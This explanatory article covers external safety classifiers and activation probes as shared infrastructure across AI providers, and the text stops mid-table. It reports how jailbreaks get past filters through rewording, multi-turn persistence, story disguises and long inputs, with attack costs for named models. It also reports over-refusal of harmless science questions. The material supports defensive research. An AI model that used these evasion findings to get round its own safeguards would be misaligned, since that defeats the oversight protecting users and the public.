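# External AI safety classifiers as shared infrastructure across providers

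## What is an external safeguard, and what would sharing one mean?

An external safeguard checks an AI model's inputs or outputs from outside the model. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. It is usually a guard model, which is a language model trained or prompted to classify text or images as allowed or not. When the guard model flags a request or an answer, the software around the main model can block it without changing the main model.

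Because the check is separate from the model, the company that built the model doesn't have to build the check. A provider, meaning any company or group that offers an AI model to others, could run a guard model that somebody else made. Many providers could run the same one, roughly as many mail servers consult one spam blocklist. The amount of protection would depend on how well the classifier works with models its makers never tested it on, and on who maintains it.

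### Safety training and external safeguards

Developers can guard against misuse by changing the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and those critiques become training material. Both methods alter the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that this gives only statistical assurance. Training examples cover a small part of what people may type, and a model trained to be cautious often refuses harmless requests as well.

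An external safeguard does not change the model's weights. Ramnauth and colleagues give two examples, OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, which sort prompts and answers into preset categories such as self-harm or hate speech. A provider can update or swap such a classifier without retraining anything, which is much of its appeal, but the classifier can use only the visible content. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it works, has more information. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, consider such probes harder to evade in many cases than text-only filters. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it reads, so it cannot be shared across different models.

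The word "safeguard" usually includes both a model's own refusals and the classifiers around it. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses it for any technical measure a developer takes to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Test results for "a model's safeguards" therefore tend to combine the effects of both.

One recent test measured a model's own refusals separately from the effect of external safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations of one OpenAI model, all of which initially had the same underlying weights. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, asked for help evading the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, the first version refused 2.1% of the requests,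 although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same condition. With the full production safeguards on, every request was blocked. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

So the outer layer compensated for a lapse in training that the developer had apparently not noticed. SecureBio still wants both layers, because a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent) may evade a classifier, and providers sometimes turn classifiers off for customers they trust.

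### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a student asks a chat service why a certain bacterium resists antibiotics. Before the main model receives the question, the service runs an input check, in which a guard model scores the question from 0 to 1 for "help with biological weapons". If the score is 0.3 and the service's limit is 0.5, the question goes through and the main model drafts a reply. An output check then scores the draft, often together with the question. If that score is also under the limit, the student sees the reply.

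The output check exists because an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. Timm and colleagues advise that filters check the conversation so far, not just single messages, because someone can spread a harmful purpose over several turns. They also advise checking text inside images.

If the student's question had scored 0.6, the service could have shown a refusal. It could also have passed the question to a less capable model, as happens with some requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or let the answer through and queued the exchange for review. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower check in parallel with the answer, so the user does not wait and the company can still step in.

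Checking everything with a large guard model takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company reduces this. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out content that might be relevant to the topic, and only that content goes to Safety Reasoner, a slower model that reasons through a written policy. Even so, this kind of safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some launches.

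### What "works with any model" can mean

When people say a classifier works with any model, they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Sharing a safeguard may mean that it works across vendors. A guard model that takes in plain text can technically be placed in front of Claude, Gemini or a downloaded model. It may be less accurate on some of them, because models differ in how they phrase things and in what they are able to reveal. Transfer is the usual term for how well a classifier keeps its accuracy on a model, task, language or policy it wasn't built for.

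They may mean that it keeps working across new versions of one model. The GPT-6.2 result is encouraging because the model's own refusals almost vanished from one version to the next, while the system with classifiers still refused everything. But that result covers only one vendor protecting its own product on one task. Behaviour also shifts between releases. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of a fixed set of 542 biology prompts on models already in public use. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A provider that runs its own copy of a guard model can at least keep that part of the system fixed until it chooses to change it.

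Or they may mean that it works across products, which is harder because products differ in what they ought to allow. A virology laboratory and a children's homework app could run the same model and need opposite decisions on the same question. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that one model may carry different safeguards on different platforms and for different classes of customer, and asks developers to report on each major configuration separately. Some guard models come with a set list of harm categories, while others apply whatever policy the provider supplies. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which no general list of harms would include.

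### What providers could share

The most literal way to share a classifier is to publish its weights. OpenAI did this in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, released in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model. A year later, the company Musubi added a much smaller guard model to a common library run by ROOST, a nonprofit that publishes open-source safety tools (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*). A provider that downloads weights keeps its users' messages on its own machines, and nobody can withdraw the file. However, the provider has to pay for the hardware and install improvements itself, and attackers can download the same file and practise attacks on it.

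With a hosted classification service, the maker keeps the weights and runs the classifier, while providers send it content and receive a verdict. The Moderation API works this way. In November 2026 OpenAI also began to offer a classifier for child sexual abuse images, free to organisations that apply and are approved, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). The maker of a hosted service can improve it for every customer at once, but an outage also affects every customer, and providers have to share users' content with the maker.

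Companies can also share data about known abuse without sharing a classifier. The established example is hash matching, in which a service compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal material. For language models, the equivalent would be sharing reports of jailbreaks that work, but companies first need a way to rate how serious each jailbreak is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for a common severity scale modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws.

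The last possibility is a common minimum standard. Providers agree on what their safeguards must withstand, and each builds its own. According to the GovAI report, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends shared benchmarks that include results for harmless prompts wrongly blocked. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Two companies could meet the same standard without sharing any software, so a standard avoids the risk of a single component failing everywhere. However, it does not help a provider that lacks the means to comply.

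In practice the forms overlap. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) explains that Coop, a free tool for reviewing content, has built-in connections to detection services from Google and OpenAI and to Meta's open-source hash matching. By installing Coop, a small platform gets both two hosted services and a system of shared signals.

### Counting a classifier's errors

Any of these arrangements is only as useful as the classifier's decisions, and four terms help describe those decisions. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The threshold is the score above which the system flags an item, like the limit of 0.5 in the student's case. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

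Unlike the other measures, precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. For example, a service might receive one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and screen them with a classifier that has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

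The classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones, since 1% of 999,900 is 9,999. Precision is 90 divided by 10,089, or about 0.9%, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *p* at one in ten thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000. By the same formula, this classifier would have a precision of almost 99% on a test set in which half the items are harmful, which is why published test results can mislead.

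The arithmetic also explains OpenAI's two-stage design. A fast first check flags about 10,000 of a million requests. Suppose a slower second check keeps 90% of the harmful requests among these and clears 99% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones flagged, so nearly half the flags are correct, but 19 harmful requests now get through instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes, which is optimistic if both were trained on similar examples.

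Real classifiers fall short of these round figures. To score hundreds of thousands of answers, FAR.AI built an automated grader, which is itself a classifier, and compared it with human judgement on 600 examples. Timm and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a recall of 76.4%. Among biology answers, the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks. That is acceptable for research that can tolerate an undercount. On the imaginary service above, the same false-positive rate would produce about 23,000 wrong flags.

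Wrong flags block legitimate use. Ponak and colleagues open their guide with an example from 1996, when residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for AOL because of four letters in the town's name. More recently, the testing company Vals AI let a weaker Claude model retry whatever Claude Fable 5 refused, and the pair scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Yet across all of Vals AI's tests, the difference was only about a fifth of a percentage point. The average false-positive rate can be very low even when nearly all of the errors affect scientists, who ask the questions that resemble dangerous ones.

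For this reason, some evaluators now score both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) observes that a model that refused everything would top a ranking based on refusals alone, so the Artificial Analysis index combines the two measures, giving refusals more weight.

### Why people propose sharing

One argument for sharing classifiers is that they are expensive to build. OpenAI says a traditional classifier needs thousands of hand-picked examples and must be retrained whenever the policy changes. gpt-oss-safeguard works from a written policy instead, but classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. A small company that hosts somebody else's model for a few hundred customers is unlikely to have the examples or the staff to train one. ROOST, which exists to give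 safety tools away, says they should not be "a luxury reserved for tech giants". ROOST would be expected to think so, but one developer has spent up to 16% of a launch's computing power on safety reasoning, which is good evidence that the work is beyond most small providers.

The other argument is that a misuser refused by one model can try another, so careless providers limit how well careful ones can protect the public. To measure how uneven the protection is, FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models under the same conditions for its AI Security Leaderboard, which it launched in July 2026. The test requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in one of these domains. It then estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would spend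 to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

Two models held and two did not. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

- Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, yielded no universal jailbreak. If one exists, finding it this way would probably cost more than $14,000.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, broke for under $300; Timm and colleagues put the cost at about $278.
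- Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, broke for $58, and for $24 in its weakest domain.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. When an experienced tester chose the combinations by hand, Timm and colleagues found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for the other two models. Newer versions did not reliably do better. Grok 4.5 closed the biological gaps that the tester had found in Grok 4.3 but did as badly or worse in the other four domains.

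These numbers support the argument about misusers much more than the argument about cost. Google has the engineers and money to build its own classifier, so the lack of a free one does not explain its results. FAR.AI also tested each product as a whole, so its figures do not separate the effect of external classifiers from the effects of training or monitors inside the model. Timm and colleagues recommend independent input and output filters, but as one layer among several, because rewording or disguising content often gets it past a filter that reads only text.

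"Held" also needs care, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a covert test in spring 2026 in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok refused investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, who kept talking. Within 12 hours per service, the investigators had information from all four that the office judged viable for planning an attack. The models were not necessarily the versions that FAR.AI tested that summer, but a fixed set of attacks does not test for this kind of persistence.

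Later measurements also vary between models, though they use a different scale. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against biological misuse. In November 2026 that chance was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At either rate, someone who can try a hundred times would probably succeed at least once.

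FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, alongside the leaderboard. The standard names a set of widely available jailbreak techniques and ways to combine them. A model meets it if no known or easily found instance of these techniques or combinations reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues state that passing does not make a model secure, but that failing means attackers can break it in ways other companies already prevent. All the defences the standard calls for are public and used by more than one developer. It prescribes no particular classifier, so a provider may meet it with its own guard model, a borrowed one, or better training of the model itself. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make meeting the standard a condition of public purchasing, which would give providers an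 incentive to close the gap that free tools alone do not provide.

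## How does a classifier that works with any model make its decision?

A provider that wants to borrow a classifier, whether to meet a standard like FAR.AI's or to protect its users, can choose from several designs. Nearly all are guard models that read plain text, and they differ mainly in how they get their rules. A fixed-taxonomy classifier learns a set list of harm categories in training. A policy-conditioned classifier reads the provider's own rule each time it makes a judgment. A constitutional classifier learns from examples that another AI model wrote to illustrate a document of rules.

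### A fixed list of categories

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for open guard models in 2023. Meta took a language model that could already follow instructions and trained it on prompts and answers labelled by type of risk. The classifier receives a prompt, alone or with its answer, and writes either "safe" or "unsafe", with "unsafe" followed by a code for the category. The provider's software then acts on the code. It might block a request about weapons but show a helpline number after one about self-harm.

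*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a newer guard model, says that earlier open models of this kind use roughly 9 to 14 categories. OpenAI says that a conventionally trained classifier is never given the policy behind its labels. People use the policy to sort examples into two groups, and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes them. If most of the training examples that mention guns are threats, it may learn that the word "gun" is suspicious.

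The fixed list makes a classifier easier to share. Every provider that runs the same file with the same settings gets the same verdicts, so one careful test can serve them all. But identical verdicts are a drawback when platforms have different needs. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) notes that content suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental-health platform, yet most guard models give it the same label in both places. A few fixed-list models allow some adjustment. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, has a third label, "controversial", which a strict provider can treat as unsafe and a lenient one as safe.

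### A question asked about each text

The French company Mistral built Shieldstral so that providers could change its rules without retraining it (*Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). Each input has three parts that the provider controls. The first sets the context and how strict to be. The second is a single yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The third is the content, which may be a prompt, an answer, both, or an image.

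The decision takes one step. After processing a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a raw score for how well it would fit next. Shieldstral uses only the scores for "yes" and "no". If these are *y* and *n*, the result is

*s* = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*))

The value *s* is the probability of "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and it depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 0.5. If "yes" leads by 1.2, *s* is about 0.77, and if "no" leads by 3, *s* is about 0.05. Mistral's default threshold is 0.5, so the software would flag the content at 0.77. A provider that wanted fewer false alarms could raise the threshold to 0.8 and let that content through.

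The classifier has to answer the specific question it is given, even when the text seems unsafe in general. A passage about a kidnapping is alarming, but the right answer to "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?" may still be "no". To train Shieldstral to make this distinction, Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one, then paired the new text with a question about each rule. The full training set has about 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million built from public text datasets, 4.4 million from the rewriting method and 4.5 million with images.

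A version trained only on public data caught 46% of violations on a validation set whose rules were worded and grouped differently from those in training. Adding the rewritten pairs raised recall to 95% but lowered precision from 91% to 76%. Blending the weights of several versions then raised precision to 92% and lowered recall to 86%.

Guard-model developers usually report such results as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high:

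F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the final test of unfamiliar rules, Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3%, against 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. For comparison, a classifier that answered "yes" to everything would have had an F1 of 77% on the validation set, where about 62% of the items were violations. The rules were only partly unfamiliar, because 10 of the test's 12 broad areas of harm had a rough counterpart in the training data. The result is therefore good evidence that a provider can redraw the boundaries between familiar harms, but weaker evidence that the classifier can apply a rule on a new subject, such as cheating in a video game.

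Across the standard text tests, Shieldstral averaged 84.9%, the same as the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard. On image tests it averaged 83.8%, and the next-best model 77.6%. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the page that accompanies the download, gives the scores for individual tests. These are some of them, in per cent:

| Test | Shieldstral (3 billion parameters) | gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) |
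|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.1 | 87.3 | 74.3 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1 | 79.8 | 51.0 |
| HarmBench, prompts | 99.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 81.4 | 84.0 | 73.9 |
| Aegis v2, answers | 87.2 | 75.2 | 64.7 |
| RTP-LX, prompts in 28 languages | 70.3 | 83.9 | 43.9 |

Mistral ran these tests on its own product, but its figures for Llama Guard 4 are close to those in *HaloGuard 1.0*, which reports 51.3% on ToxicChat and 73.0% on WildGuardTest. The low scores are harder to interpret because each test defines harm differently. RTP-LX, for example, counts toxic language as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves RTP-LX out of its evaluation because a user who swears at a chatbot isn't asking for help with anything dangerous, and the HaloGuard classifier correctly ignores the message. So a low F1 can mean that a classifier detects harm badly, or that it defines harm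 differently from the people who labelled the test.

Like precision, F1 depends on how common harmful items are. The imaginary classifier from the previous section, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would have an F1 of 94% on a test in which half the items are harmful. On the imaginary service, where one request in ten thousand is harmful, its F1 would be below 2%.

Mistral says the classifier's reliability varies between languages and subjects, its training labels contain errors, and encoded text, transliterated text or very long documents can make it less reliable. Mistral trained it on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and advises users to stay within that length. It also recommends one question per call, so a provider with ten separate rules needs ten calls, unless one broad question about whether the content is unsafe is enough. But each call takes little compute, and the model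 runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

However, letting providers word their own questions makes the classifier harder to test. Two providers that word their questions differently are in effect running different classifiers, so an evaluation of one is only limited evidence of how the other performs.

### Reasoning through a written policy

gpt-oss-safeguard also reads the provider's rules at the time of use, but it takes a full written policy and thinks before it answers. The model first writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies to the content, and then gives a verdict. Calvi and colleagues suggest that this lets it break an unfamiliar policy down into more familiar parts. If a verdict looks wrong, a developer can read the reasoning and reword the policy. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement, rewarding it when its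 judgements matched those of human experts.

The extra steps take time. According to OpenAI's page for the larger version, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, that model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, and the smaller version uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion. The smaller one therefore does about as much computation per token as Shieldstral, but Shieldstral needs only one output token, while gpt-oss-safeguard may write a long passage. Providers can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. It returns a label without a score, so a provider that gets too many false alarms has no threshold to adjust and has to edit the policy instead.

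OpenAI also tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. Under this scoring, a classifier that is right 95% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 77% of the time, assuming independent errors. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better than gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model that OpenAI describes as larger. On ToxicChat, a simpler task with one short policy, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher.

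OpenAI recommends the reasoning approach when a harm is new or changing, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, the provider has few examples, or explanations matter more than speed. For complex risks that call for the highest accuracy, it says training a dedicated classifier may be worth the time. Help with biological weapons seems to be such a risk, but few providers have tens of thousands of good examples of people seeking it, and collecting them would be difficult and dangerous.

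### Training examples generated from written rules

Anthropic addressed that shortage by having an AI model write the examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Unlike in Constitutional AI, the model used these rules to write training data for a separate classifier.

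The process has four stages:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers that cover every item on both lists.
2. Other prompts translate and rephrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has read descriptions of jailbreak techniques invents further attacks.
4. The developers train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, adding a large pool of ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.

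The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so the service can stop it partway through. When a new danger appears, the developers edit the constitution and generate new training data from it. The finished classifier does not take the constitution as input, so a provider that only downloads the classifier is as bound by the developers' choices as a Llama Guard user is.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model's. One apparent success was due to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version,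 which they tested only against automated attacks. The model refused over 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. Neither version therefore had both a long human test and an acceptable refusal rate, although a system in Anthropic's later work did.

Anthropic did not release those classifiers. HaloGuard 1.0, released in July 2026 by the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India, is an open version of the idea. Its developers wrote a constitution with 2,940 subcategories and generated about 1.26 million training records from it. For every harmful subcategory, they also wrote a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the purpose. Arson, for example, is paired with fire investigation. The pairs are meant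 to stop the classifier from treating a word like "accelerant" as proof of bad intent.

The smaller HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters, and once the data existed, its developers trained it in eight hours on two data-centre graphics cards. Over seven tests, it averaged an F1 of 90.9%, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%, and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. The best rival, with 7 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 87.0%. The larger HaloGuard, with 4 billion parameters, reached 92.1%. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the larger model's false-positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another, so it is unclear whether the extra size reduces false positives.

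HaloGuard's lead may be overstated. Some of its training data comes from the public training portions of several of the tests, including ToxicChat and WildGuard, where its lead was largest. The developers kept out the test questions themselves, but the classifier had still been trained on prompts in the same style, which made its task easier than it would be on a real service. The developers also reviewed 1,420 of its errors and concluded that about half were mistakes in the tests, such as marking "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. Correcting these cut the share of missed harm from 9.5% to 3.1%, but the reviewers judged each case by HaloGuard's own constitution, which favours HaloGuard. The same review found that 97% of its false alarms were real errors.

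HaloGuard checks prompts only, so a provider would need something else to check answers. The classifier also flagged over 60% of harmless prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, which would make the small version unusable for many people who speak them. The developers attribute these errors to limited training data in those languages.

### Reading the protected model's own activations

All of these classifiers process the text a second time, in a separate model. An activation probe avoids most of that work by reusing the main model's activations, thousands of numbers for each token that hold much of what the model has worked out about the text so far. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

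*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

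An earlier Anthropic study of cheap monitors measured what this saving costs in accuracy. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained several detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information on biological weapons. They then tested the detectors on some 6,500 harmful prompts, including ones that people had used to attack other classifiers, and on harmless prompts. The comparison covered false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, since a detector with more false alarms would be of little use. For commercial reasons the team gave illustrative costs, as a share of the cost of running the main model:

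| Detector | Added computing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Below the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
| Probe on a running average of token scores | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | About equal to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The two probes in the table have the same weights. The first averages over the whole prompt, so a dangerous sentence in a long document has almost no effect on the score. The second scores each token, smooths the scores and keeps the highest value. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used detectors that need little computation to decide which prompts a full-size classifier should check, which reduced computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. They did not try to evade the detectors directly, and they call for such tests before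 anyone relies on the detectors.

In 2026 both Anthropic and Google reported on probes in real products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work that led Google to use probes to detect cyberattack requests in its Gemini products. The main difficulty was very long inputs, where a simple averaging probe missed 99% of hidden attacks. A redesigned probe, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed 3%, although it was trained only on short inputs.

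The redesigned probe had an overall error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Flash checked only the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than for either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. These overall figures make every method look better at catching attacks than it is, because the formula gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. The probe alone missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, compared with 21% of the disguised attacks for Flash. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

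### Cheap detectors belong to one model

Anthropic's 2026 results allow a direct comparison because the company built a cascade of text classifiers both with and without a probe. The table compares four of its systems, with the compute used by the older input and output classifiers set at 100. A serious hole is a jailbreak that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

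| System | Needs activations? | Relative cost | Serious holes per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | No | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | No | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | No | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | Yes | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

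In the last system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the text classifier, and the final score combines the results of both. The cheapest system that could in principle protect another company's model costs eight times as much as this one. The difference in security is less certain, because the last two rows rest on five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts and one in 198,000, and counts that small could easily differ by chance. Still, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage text system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

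The probe also adds information that a second text classifier does not. The calculation in the previous section assumed that a second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less closely related than those of two text classifiers, even though the training examples came from the same source. So combining a probe with a text classifier helped more than combining two text classifiers. But on its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

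A probe works only with the model it was trained on, because each weight applies to a particular activation, and another model may have a different number of activations with different meanings. Anthropic trained one probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for its experiments, but used activations from Sonnet 4.5 in the production system. A company with labelled examples and access to the model's internals can retrain a probe with little compute. A company that uses someone else's model over the internet normally sees only text, so it cannot build a probe.

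The training examples can be reused across models. Sharma and colleagues note that data generated from a constitution can train many kinds of safeguard, including probes. A shared project could therefore distribute rules and training data, and each company that holds a model's weights could train its own probe. This would recover much of the saving. However, the data would include realistic requests for help with weapons, and perhaps answers to them, so the project could not publish it freely. Smaller companies that only resell access to a model would still depend on text classifiers.

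### A limit on what any weaker filter can guarantee

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that external filters have a more fundamental problem than cost. Their main theorem concerns a filter that checks prompts for a model that is not fully trusted. The filter's makers can send the model as many test prompts as they like, but they cannot look inside it. The theorem states that for some models no such filter works, however well it is designed, because someone can write harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell apart from harmless ones.

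The proof needs three main assumptions:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model it protects.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. Otherwise a filter could succeed by blocking everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve, even with many machines working in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe in them but have not proved that they exist.

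The first assumption matches normal practice, since a filter as large as the main model would roughly double the cost. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter were as capable as the main model, a provider might as well use the filter's model instead. They also prove versions of the result for much stronger filters, but in these versions the main model and the malicious user cooperate through a secret or a published key.

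Checking answers does not fully solve the problem. Ball and colleagues prove that a filter can mistake some harmful answers for harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. This result applies when the harm is hard to recognise from the text, as with a business plan that quietly shuts out certain customers. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Weapons instructions in plain language are closer to that case, so a provider has good reason to check answers as well as prompts.

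The theorem does not show that any model on sale has this weakness. Ball and colleagues designed the models in the proof to make it work, and they call the models' behaviour contrived. The theorem also doesn't show how often a filter would fail against real attackers, most of whom use known tricks. Anthropic's text classifiers are smaller than the models they protect, and attackers still needed many thousands of attempts to find each serious vulnerability. Ball and colleagues answer the objection that their models are artificial by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that once seemed purely theoretical have led to real losses. One such flaw cost users of the Ethereum network over $60 million in 2016.

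The conclusion that safety "cannot be achieved" with external filters is right if it means a guarantee against every possible model and prompt. The proof does not show that filters are useless, or that access to a model's internals would be enough. It does not cover detectors that read activations, and Google's results show that these detectors also miss attacks.

The first assumption is especially important for shared filters, because a guard model that many providers can afford will usually be much smaller than their main models. If a provider upgrades its main model but keeps the same guard model, the gap in computing power between the two may widen with each release.

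## Does detection carry over to new models, tasks and languages?

The makers of a shared guard model will not have tested it on every service that borrows it. A service can differ from their tests in five ways:

- Another vendor's model writes the answers.
- A new version of the same model writes them.
- The model does a different kind of task, such as operating software instead of chatting.
- Users write in another language.
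- The provider has a different policy on what to block.

A classifier's good result on one model, task or language is weak evidence that it will do well on another. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 85% on a standard set of chat prompts but 10% on records of AI agents at work.

### A new protected model

A guard model that checks only prompts gives the same verdicts whichever model it protects, because it never receives the answers. Transfer between vendors therefore matters mainly for guards that check answers. A more capable model may still do more harm with a prompt that gets through.

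Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested this by keeping 18 guard models fixed and changing the source of the answers. They gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and a copy of each that someone had edited to suppress refusals. Three larger language models labelled the results by majority vote. The guards included Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and Google's ShieldGemma. These are some of their F1 scores on the final answers, in per cent:

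| Guard model | Answers from Qwen models | Answers from Gemma models | Difference |
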